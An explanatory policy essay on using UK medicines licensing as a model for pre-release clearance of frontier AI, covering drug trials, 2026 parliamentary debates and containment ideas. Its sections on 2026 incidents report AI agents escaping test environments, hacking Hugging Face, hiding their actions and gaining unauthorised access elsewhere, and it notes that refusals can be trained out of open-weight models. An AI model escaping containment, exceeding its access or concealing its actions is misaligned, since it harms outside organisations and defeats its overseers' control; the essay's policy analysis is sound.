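# UK medicines approval as a model for clearing frontier AI models before release

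## How UK medicines approval works and why it is proposed for AI

With some exceptions, nobody may sell or supply a medicine in the United Kingdom without a licence called a marketing authorisation. To get one for a new medicine, a company must persuade the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) that its evidence is good enough. A requirement that a public authority approve a product before it goes on the market is called pre-clearance. Few products need it. A toaster must also meet safety standards, for example, but its maker judges whether it meets them and decides when to start selling it.

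General-purpose AI models face neither sort of rule. As of December 2026, no UK law requires a developer to get approval before releasing one, however capable it is. Proposals to regulate powerful models like drugs go back to at least 2017. They gained support in Westminster in 2026, after incidents that summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. The ban on selling unapproved drugs, which is often all that people have in mind when they make the comparison, depends on a larger approval system. The easiest way to understand that system is to follow a single drug through it.

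### One medicine, from laboratory to pharmacy

Lecanemab, the Japanese company Eisai's treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, is an antibody that helps clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Researchers first tested it in the laboratory and in animals to learn how it worked and which doses were harmful, then moved on to trials in people, which run in phases. A phase 1 trial gives a drug to a few dozen people, mainly to see whether they tolerate it. Phase 2 looks for a useful dose and some sign of an effect, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough people to show whether it works. Anyone running such a trial at a UK site needs permission from the MHRA and a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before the first dose, so public oversight starts years before the drug goes on sale.

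Lecanemab's phase 3 trial enrolled 1,795 people for 18 months and gave half of them a placebo. Those on the drug declined about 27% more slowly, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Doctors still argue about whether patients would notice it. Scans showed brain swelling in about one in eight people on the drug, mostly without symptoms.

Eisai then applied for its marketing authorisation. Such an application contains the results of the laboratory work and trials, and an account of how the factory makes the medicine and keeps batches consistent. The MHRA's assessors, who include doctors, toxicologists, pharmacists and statisticians, review it and send the company questions. The company produces the evidence and pays a fee to have it examined. The assessors do not normally run their own trials, but MHRA inspectors can visit the factories and trial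 sites to check whether the paperwork matches what happened there.

The MHRA usually also asks the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM), an independent expert committee, whether to authorise a new type of medicine. It must consult the CHM before refusing authorisation on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. The legal power to decide belongs to the "licensing authority", which in law means health ministers. In practice, officials at the MHRA, an agency of the health department, take the decisions on ministers' behalf.

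A marketing authorisation covers a particular product for a stated use in a specified group of patients. In August 2024, for example, the MHRA authorised lecanemab, but not for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who have the highest risk of bleeding and swelling in the brain. Authorisation does not determine whether the National Health Service will pay for a medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges value for money, rejected lecanemab in draft guidance on the same day.

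Regulators approve medicines on limited knowledge, so the law provides for monitoring and changes after approval. About 900 people took lecanemab in the phase 3 trial. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300 (at 95% confidence), so rarer harms may come to light only when many more patients take the drug. Pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm after a medicine is in use, is meant to detect them. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and companies must by law pass on the reports they receive. To change an authorised medicine or its terms, which the law calls a variation, a company must notify the MHRA or get its approval. If the balance of benefit and risk turns out worse than it looked, the licensing authority can change, suspend or revoke the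 authorisation.

### Thalidomide and the Medicines Act

Britain had almost none of this in 1958, when the Distillers Company began selling thalidomide, a German sedative that it advertised as safe in pregnancy. No general law required Distillers to show a public authority that this was true. Thalidomide damages the developing embryo, and Distillers withdrew it at the end of 1961, after doctors had linked it to missing and shortened limbs. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the applicant for better data and never approved the drug. This is a large part of why people who want a strict regulator for a new technology tend to ask for "an FDA".

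The British government first responded in 1963 by setting up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers. The drug companies' trade associations promised that their members would not test a new medicine in trials or sell it against the committee's advice. The Medicines Act 1968 then created the licensing authority and made it unlawful to sell a medicine without a licence, under a system that began work in 1971. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 later replaced most of the Act and decades of amending rules, many of which had implemented European law, and they remain the main source of UK medicines law. Britain therefore ran a voluntary clearance system for more than seven years before the compulsory one took over, and its present arrangements for AI look more like the voluntary system.

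### Frontier models and the AI Security Institute

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text and other data well, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks on a computer. Its abilities come from this training rather than being programmed one at a time, so engineers find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards, and they may miss things.

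Medicines approval is an awkward fit for frontier AI. Lecanemab has one use, and the MHRA could assess whether it was good enough for that use. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. The same model may draft a tax letter and look for security flaws in a bank's software. The risks that prompt talk of approval come from what the model can do or help people do, and they depend a good deal on who is using it.

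They also depend on how the developer releases it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own computers, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can restrict harmful use or behaviour with safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits, and can tighten them or cut off access later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights. The developer gives up nearly all of that control, and a user with modest skills can train the refusals out of a copy. The committee observed that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. It also observed that most of the firms building the most advanced models of either kind are headquartered in the United States or China, outside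 UK jurisdiction.

The UK examines frontier AI models mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them by agreement with developers. Elizabeth Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, described it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI, and said its primary role is to test new models before and after release. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Much of its work is dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement he made to Parliament as AI minister, said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists.

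AISI lacks legal power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that it "is not a regulator" and pointed out the limits of relying on developers' goodwill. A developer can release a new model without showing it to the institute first, or keep quiet about an incident, and nobody has to act if the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. If the MHRA were on the same footing, a company could decline to send it trial results, or could send them, be told that the drug looked dangerous, and sell it anyway. AISI may well have more influence than that suggests, since developers have reasons to want its expertise and its good opinion. But it lacks the industry-wide promise to follow its advice that the old Committee on Safety of Drugs had.

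### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

The proposal to regulate AI as governments regulate drugs began in the United States, before chatbots made it popular. A 2024 study of the comparison by the AI Now Institute, a research group, traced the idea to "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms because their effects are hard to predict from their design. He also argued that the FDA had met steep resistance at every stage but had become established because it could respond to health crises and prevent them. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later called for drug-style trials of algorithms, with trigger points so that only some products would get the full review, as with pharmaceuticals and nutritional supplements.

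In May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, asked a US Senate judiciary subcommittee for a safety review like the FDA's before any model is widely deployed, and for an agency that would monitor products in use and could recall them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for something similar at the same hearing. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to have the power to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment. That year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a paper on frontier AI regulation that raised the possibility of requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported pre-approval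 of certain AI systems by a regulator similar to the FDA.

Opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that licensing would cause stagnation and end the United States' lead in computing, which they attributed to the freedom of the previous quarter century. The AI Now Institute's researchers liked that pre-market approval makes companies responsible for vetting their systems before release. But they worried that it could become "check-box certification", draw attention away from laws that agencies can already enforce, and give large firms a chance to capture the regulator. Since Thierer and Chilson objected to the effects of a working approval process, while AI Now feared one that only appears to work, evidence for one objection does little to settle the other.

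Two further studies looked beyond the approval decision itself. Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein studied the FDA for lessons about foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) and concluded that its strength lay in supervising products throughout their lives, from before the design stage to monitoring on the market. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote the standard history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell analysed what approval regulation would require of AI.

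### The UK takes it up in 2026

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, but has not introduced the legislation. The closest thing Rough found in October 2026 was the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gives ministers powers to make rules on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not yet used those powers.

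Events in the summer of 2026 made this harder to defend. In the most prominent, as Rough recounted, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped the test environment during an internal evaluation, got onto the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that evaluation. The closest equivalent in medicines is the rules on trials.

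Ross Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their technology's risks. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he advised those companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A medicines regulator would enforce that rule, but Narayan could only address it to developers. The government has been unwilling to impose a pre-release requirement that no other country shares.

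The government proposed some new powers on 19 October, when ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated purpose was to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and secondary legislation and an industry consultation were to follow. Elle Smith (2026) criticises the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* and interprets it much more broadly. On her reading, the government would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and apply sanctions to those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model and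 its developer could both come within the Bill as a critical supplier.

Smith objected mainly to the procedure, because ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps a single day for either House to examine it. The clause was still a proposal before Parliament when she wrote on 24 October. Even on her reading, it is a power to inspect and to order tests. It would give the government some of the access that AISI now has to ask for, but a developer could still release a model without permission.

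MPs gave the fullest British account of what is missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of both companies, Meta and Google DeepMind. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, complained that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". The committee's report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. The right-hand column below lists the nearest arrangement for medicines to each gap, inferred from medicines law.

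| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest arrangement for medicines |
|---|---|
| I. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks |
| II. Statutory powers of access to models | Applicants must hand over their data, and inspectors may visit |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | MHRA assessors and the CHM examine the company's evidence |
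| IV. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Trials in people need prior permission |
| V. Safety evidence before release | The application for a marketing authorisation |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Companies must report suspected side effects |
| VII. Powers to restrict or halt deployment | The licensing authority can suspend or revoke an authorisation |
| VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing close, since companies can recall a medicine |
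| IX. Liability and redress | General product-liability law |
| X. Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

Gaps V and VII come closest to the drug-approval idea, but it is easy to read too much into them. A duty to produce safety evidence before release becomes pre-clearance only if someone other than the developer has to accept the evidence. Otherwise the developer can file it and release the model anyway. The committee leaned towards public judgment on this point, holding that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

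Pre-clearance bars a company from selling a medicine until the regulator approves it. A power to stop deployment would instead let a developer carry on unless a public body intervened, so that body would have to notice the danger, gather evidence and act, possibly within days. Medicines law includes both powers, but Parliament could enact either without the other.

The committee set out five approaches that it thought might all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm, and an international convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm differs most from drug approval because, like the general duties in health and safety law, it would let developers decide whether to release a model and hold them accountable for the result.

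On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told the Doha Forum in Qatar that technological change was "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). She called on both American and Chinese developers to let outsiders test their models before public release, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She also said that AISI receives 0.004% of global spending on AI.

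The British spy chief appealed to developers' consciences. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and urged her listeners "not to wait to be compelled", according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She argued for testing early because "released models cannot be recalled", which is true of open weights but much less true of hosted models, whose developers can shut off access. Unlike Distillers, which could take thalidomide off the shelves in 1961, the developer of an open-weight model cannot retrieve the copies that other people have made, so any testing meant to affect its release has to come first.

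## What the law forbids before approval and what it allows

### The ban on sale and supply

Regulation 46 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 prohibits selling or supplying an unauthorised medicinal product, or offering to do so. Parliament first enacted this ban in 1968. "Supply" includes free samples and gifts. The ban also covers authorised medicines sold or supplied outside the terms of their authorisation, so a company that changes how it makes a drug without permission can commit the same offence as one that never applied for authorisation.

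Regulation 46 applies to any person, which in UK legislation includes a company, so it binds wholesalers, pharmacies and individuals selling slimming pills from home as well as manufacturers. It also applies before any sale. Nobody may possess an unauthorised medicine if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that someone intends to sell or supply it to another person in the UK or the European Economic Area. On similar conditions, nobody may make such a medicine or procure its sale.

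The ban on selling does not depend on what the seller knows. In 1986 the House of Lords held a pharmacy guilty under a similarly worded section of the Medicines Act 1968, even though forged prescriptions had fooled its staff. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to check what they are selling.

The ban in regulation 46 does not stop anyone from discovering an unauthorised drug, studying it in a laboratory or taking it themselves, and it does not cover sales to people outside the UK and the EEA. Homeopathic and traditional herbal products can have a lighter form of registration instead of a marketing authorisation. A European Union authorisation was also accepted until 1 January 2025, when the Human Medicines (Amendments relating to the Windsor Framework) Regulations 2024 removed that option.

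Breaking the ban is a crime, punishable in the Crown Court by an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. A company whose contractor made the product in breach of the authorisation has a defence if it told the contractor the terms and could not, with reasonable care, have known about the breach.

### Deciding what counts as a medicine

A person can go to prison for selling a medicine without permission, so sellers need to be able to tell beforehand whether a product counts as one. Regulation 2 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 gives two definitions of a medicinal product, and a substance that meets either is a medicine.

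The first part of the definition covers any substance that the seller presents as able to prevent or treat disease in people. Tap water sold as a cancer cure is therefore a medicinal product, even though it does nothing. The second part covers substances that people may use to restore, correct or modify a physiological function through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action, or to make a medical diagnosis. A hormone tablet can fall under this part even if the seller calls it a food supplement.

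A seller can usually apply both tests without running a trial, because it knows what its label claims and roughly what the active ingredient does. Safety is a separate question that the regulator can settle later. For hard cases, Part 9 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 provides a procedure for "borderline products". The MHRA issues a provisional determination, and the seller can contest it in writing or at a hearing before the MHRA issues a final one.

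Even a long-established definition can miss dangerous products. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that herbal mixtures containing synthetic cannabinoids, which German shops had sold as legal highs, were not medicinal products under the European directive behind the British definition. The mixtures altered how the body worked, but people took them only to get intoxicated, and they were harmful and had no health benefit. Parliament dealt with such substances separately, in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016.

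### Lawful supply without a marketing authorisation

Regulation 46 allows the supply of an unapproved medicine for use in an authorised clinical trial, because otherwise companies could not gather the evidence they need to get approval. Part 10 contains further exceptions, including an early access scheme for promising drugs and temporary authorisation during a public health threat.

The exception that prescribers use day to day is for "specials", which manufacturers make to order for patients whose needs no authorised product meets. A child who cannot swallow tablets may need a liquid version of a drug sold only as a tablet, or a patient may be allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. The prescriber orders the special for a patient in their own care and takes responsibility for using it. The manufacturer needs a licence to make specials and may not solicit the order. There is no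 national cap on specials, but a professional must decide that a particular patient needs each one, which keeps companies from using the exception to market an unapproved drug.

AI regulators might want something similar, so that a hospital or a team defending a power grid could use a model before it was cleared for general release. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a special mostly endangers the patient who takes it, while a model made available to a vetted user can harm strangers if the user is careless or someone steals their login.

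### Clinical trials as an earlier gate

The main provisions on authorising UK trials changed on 28 April 2026, when the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 took effect. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, can now submit one application for both MHRA and ethics review (Moran, *Biggest overhaul of UK clinical trials rules in 20 years*, 2026). Elfaghi's *UK clinical trial regulations reform 2026* gives a target of 30 days for the combined decision and describes a notification route for lower-risk trials of medicines that are already authorised. Sponsors must follow good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials and recording their results. Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) describes this as bringing a risk-proportionate approach into UK law.

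The application includes a protocol, which sets out who will receive the drug, at what dose, who will monitor them and what would make the researchers stop. Permission covers that plan, and the sponsor needs further approval for a change as large as doubling the top dose or enrolling children. A first trial typically starts with a small dose in a few people, and the researchers review the results before they raise the dose or add more people. This limits how many people are harmed if the reviewers have misjudged the drug.

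The danger of the antibody TGN1412 was misjudged before its first human trial in 2006. The German company TeGenero had designed it to activate certain immune cells, hoping to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times the one planned for the first volunteers. The MHRA authorised the trial and an ethics committee approved it. On 13 March, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, starting the infusions about ten minutes apart.

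The first severe headaches began about an hour after the infusions. All six men had received the drug before anyone could be sure something was wrong. Their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. All survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The MHRA's investigators found no contamination and no dosing mistake, so the drug itself had caused the harm. Researchers later discovered that the relevant immune cells in those monkeys lack the receptor that TGN1412 activates. An expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended that researchers base the first dose of drugs like this on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not just on what animals had survived. It also recommended waiting long enough after the first volunteer's dose to see how that person reacts.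 With a one-day gap, one man would probably have needed intensive care instead of six. A Russian company later tested the same antibody starting at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and its volunteers tolerated it.

Spacing out doses helps only if researchers act on what they see. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, a volunteer went into hospital one evening after several daily doses of an experimental painkiller. Staff still gave the rest of his group their next dose the following morning. He died a week later, and several of the others fell seriously ill.

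### Which act to forbid for an AI model

Anyone drafting an AI equivalent of regulation 46 would first have to choose which act to forbid. "Sell or supply" works for medicines, but people who use a hosted model receive only its answers, not the model itself, so a ban would need wording such as "make available to people in the UK". That wording would cover free chatbots, just as "supply" covers free samples, and it would apply according to where the user is rather than where the computers are. Developers could check users' locations from payment details and IP addresses, although some users would disguise theirs.

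Many businesses rent a model through a cloud company's catalogue or get it inside another firm's software, without dealing with the developer. If the ban applied only to developers, a reseller could lawfully offer an uncleared foreign model. Regulation 46 avoids this problem by binding everyone who sells a medicine. This part of the regulation would probably transfer best to AI, since the largest cloud companies have offices, data centres and customers in Britain.

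Those companies would need a way to check what they were selling. A pharmacist can look for a licence number on the box. An AI company might check a public register of cleared models, each identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights file. Strict liability would be hard on the thousands of smaller software firms that build on models they cannot inspect. A drafter might borrow the wording on possession for them, so that they broke the law only if they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the model lacked clearance.

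Publishing weights is the hardest case because it offers the model to the whole world at once, often for free, from a server that may be anywhere. Nobody can recall the copies, so a ban would have to apply to the first upload. It could bind a developer or hosting site based in the UK and stop British cloud companies from offering the model to customers. A Chinese laboratory that published weights from China would face little risk of punishment. Someone in Leeds who downloaded them to use at home would resemble a person taking an unauthorised medicine, which regulation 46 does not forbid. A ban that also covered private use would be hard to enforce without searching people's computers.

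### Reaching developers abroad

Some drug companies are also outside the UK, but their products are physical. A drug made in India reaches British patients through importers, wholesalers and pharmacies that the authorities can inspect and prosecute, and customs officers can seize parcels. A hosted model arrives over the internet, so the government's leverage would come from the developer's British offices, revenue and customers. On its critic's reading, the October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill relies on customers, since a developer would come within the Bill by supplying essential services.

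A foreign developer could also obey a ban by keeping its model out of the UK. In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing partly on the grounds that British legislation on its own could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

His argument is strongest for hosted models. A large American company with British customers would probably comply or leave, while a publisher of open weights with no British business could ignore the law. Britain might then lose access to models that their developers can monitor and restrict, but still be exposed to open-weight models that nobody controls. The outcome would depend on how much developers valued the British market and whether other countries adopted the same rule.

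The United States could regulate most of these companies directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill had not become law by December 2026. If Congress passed it, a British requirement would add much less work for American developers, because they would already be preparing evidence for a regulator at home.

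### Deciding which models need approval

A ban on releasing AI models before approval also needs to define which models it covers, as medicines law defines a medicine. The obvious criteria are the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do, and what its developer intends it for.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a Californian law of 2025 defines frontier models with a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply, much as a drug company does. But the figure is only an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can pick up much of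 its skill. Letting a model reason for longer in use also adds ability that the training total does not count. A fixed threshold would catch more and more harmless models and might still miss some dangerous ones.

Capability is closer to what people worry about, and it resembles the part of the drug definition that depends on function. But developers have to test for a model's abilities, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Users can also make a model more capable after release by connecting it to better tools or training it further. If dangerous capability alone triggered the ban, developers would have a reason not to look for it, and courts would have to decide guilt from disputed test results.

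Intended use corresponds to the part of the definition that depends on presentation, and it is the weakest of the three. A developer can call a general-purpose model an assistant and forbid harmful uses in its terms of service, but a regulator learns very little from this about what users could do with the model. Medicines have a similar gap, because doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that its authorisation does not cover. However, the doctor is trained to judge whether the unapproved use is sensible and is responsible for the decision. Most chatbot users have no such professional deciding for them. Intended use could still help in one limited way, by catching models advertised as tools for crime, however little computing power went into them.

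The most workable rule would probably combine a compute threshold with a test of capabilities. Developers would have to notify the regulator of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and test it. If the tests found specified dangerous capabilities, the model would need approval before release. The regulator would also need a power to call in smaller models that turned out to be unusually capable, and developers could challenge that decision through a procedure like the one for borderline medicines. Developers would know in advance whether a model crossed the compute threshold, and the capability test would keep most models out of the full approval process.

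### Harm before release

OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a ban on unapproved release would not have prevented the break-in. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that Anthropic later gave a similar warning that its own models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

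In a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Medicines law can concentrate on sale and trials because an unapproved drug locked in a cupboard harms nobody. An AI model running on its developer's computers can harm people if it has internet access, even if the developer never sells it.

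Developers also use unreleased models in their own work. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from AISI, which said that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company could use its strongest model this way for months without releasing it. A slow approval process might even encourage this, because the company could still use an expensive model that it could not sell.

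Some American proposals try to cover this period. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally (ARI, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either kind of deployment, and would let the commerce secretary block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three bills on frontier AI, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

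### What a trial authorisation for models would cover

If Britain adapted the trial rules for AI, it might be best to require permission just before a developer gives a model that is more capable than its predecessors a way to affect anything outside a sealed environment, such as internet access, passwords or control over the company's own software. Regulators could not require permission every time someone runs a new model, because developers run models constantly while training them.

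The developer would then specify in a protocol what the model would do, how many copies would run and for how long, what they could access, who would watch them and what would make staff shut them down. Those limits would correspond to the dose in a drug trial. A developer might start with a few copies in a sealed system, move to a small group of employees, and only later connect the model to the internet or let outside testers use it.

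The TGN1412 trial is a reason for some caution about how well this would work. An earlier, weaker model's safe behaviour is useful evidence, but like the monkey results, it can fail just when the new product differs in a way that matters. The gap between stages also has to be long enough for harm to show. A volunteer with a violent immune reaction gets a headache within about an hour, but an agent that has done something it shouldn't may leave traces that nobody reads for weeks, especially if it tries to hide them. The developer would have to check the records of one stage before starting the next, however long that took.

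Clinical trials also depend on the consent of participants, such as the men who agreed to take an experimental drug at Northwick Park. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and an ethics committee that checks consent forms would do little for outsiders in that position. Britain's rules on genetically modified microorganisms may be a better guide, because they focus on keeping the hazard inside the laboratory. Laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive of the premises they use and get its permission before starting more dangerous work.

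That approach would also suit the large number of tests. A developer may run thousands of evaluations on one model, and no regulator could review each of them within 30 days. The regulator could instead approve the facility and a class of tests, and require a new application when the developer wanted to give a model more freedom or introduce a much more capable one. The notification route for lower-risk drug trials is a precedent for letting routine work go ahead with less scrutiny.

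The UK's trial rules apply to trials in the UK, so an AI version could cover work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters but not most frontier development, which takes place abroad. Medicines regulators have some influence over foreign trials because companies need the results to get a marketing authorisation, and the MHRA can reject data from a badly run trial. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show how it had contained and monitored a model before release, and to disclose any incidents. An American company that wanted British customers would then have a reason to keep good records and take care with its internal tests. The requirement would not give that incentive to a company that kept its model for its own use, because it would not be applying for approval.

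## What an applicant must prove

Once a company has its trial results, it applies to the licensing authority for a marketing authorisation. Under regulation 58 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, the authority can grant one only if it thinks the company has established that the medicine works, and that its benefits outweigh the risks to the health of patients or the public. The medicine must also contain what the application says it contains, and the application must meet detailed rules on content, which require evidence of manufacturing quality.

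The word "established" puts the burden of proof on the company. If a trial leaves it unclear whether a drug works, the authority must refuse approval, even though nobody has shown that the drug is useless or harmful. If the authority could only halt sales, a drug with unclear results would usually stay on the market.

Under regulation 58, whether a medicine is safe enough depends on what it is for and who takes it. Many chemotherapy drugs make most patients ill and are still approved, because untreated cancer is worse, but the same rate of illness would rule out a vaccine for healthy children. Because the standard is relative, the MHRA could authorise lecanemab for some patients and exclude those at the highest risk.

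The reference to the public lets the authority count harm to people who never take the medicine. Heavy use of an antibiotic, for example, can breed resistant bacteria that infect others. Such harm is a minor concern for most medicines but would be the main one for AI models.

### What goes into the application

A company with a new drug makes a full application under regulation 50, as the government's guide *Types of application for marketing authorisations (legal basis of applications)* sets out. The company arranges its evidence on manufacturing, laboratory work and trials in the format used in most large markets, and adds summaries and the proposed instructions for use.

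The Pfizer/BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine is a well-documented example. The MHRA first allowed its use through an emergency route rather than a marketing authorisation, but assessors looked at the same kinds of evidence. The MHRA's *Summary of the Public Assessment Report for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech* begins with quality. The vaccine consists of messenger RNA inside tiny droplets of fat, and two of the four fats had never been in an authorised UK medicine. The manufacturer described how it made each component and what impurities might remain. It also compared batches from new sites and larger production runs with those used in the trial, because trial results apply only to the product the volunteers received. A government laboratory also tested each batch.

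Next, in animal studies, researchers vaccinated macaques and then exposed them to the virus. They found viral RNA in lung fluid from the unvaccinated monkeys but not from the vaccinated ones. Rats that received three weekly injections had inflammation at the injection site that cleared up within three weeks.

A study of fertility and development in rats was still under way when the MHRA made its decision in December 2020. The agency concluded that it could not give enough reassurance about use in pregnancy. It told health professionals to rule out pregnancy before vaccinating and not to vaccinate women who were breastfeeding. It had found no sign of harm to either group, but it narrowed the permitted use because the evidence was missing.

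### What a randomised trial shows

The main evidence that the vaccine worked came from a trial that randomly assigned 43,548 people to the vaccine or a placebo. Of these, 21,720 received the vaccine and 21,728 received injections of salt water. Random assignment matters because people who choose to be vaccinated may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more careful about infection. In groups this large, it spreads such differences almost evenly, including those nobody measured. Neither the participants nor the staff assessing them knew who had received what, so their expectations could not easily affect which illnesses they reported.

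The researchers had decided beforehand to count confirmed cases of Covid-19 that started at least seven days after the second dose, in people with no sign of earlier infection. They found 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost equal in size and follow-up time, so the vaccinated group had about 5% as many cases as it would have had without the vaccine, an efficacy of 95% with a range of uncertainty from 90.3% to 97.6%. If the vaccine had done nothing, a split this lopsided would have been about as likely as getting no more than eight heads in 170 coin tosses.

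The trial's 95% result covered only about two months after vaccination for the typical participant. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that there were no data beyond that at the time of the first authorisation. The trial also recorded only ten severe cases, nine of them in the placebo group, so the evidence of protection against severe disease was encouraging but much weaker than the evidence for all cases.

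### Harms too rare for a trial to find

A trial large enough to show that a vaccine works can still miss a serious side effect. SPS's *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*, a commentary for NHS pharmacists, noted that only about 20,000 people had received the vaccine and highlighted the question of whether unexpected harms would appear as more people received it.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this problem called the rule of three. If a side effect affects each person independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* people has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. This rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

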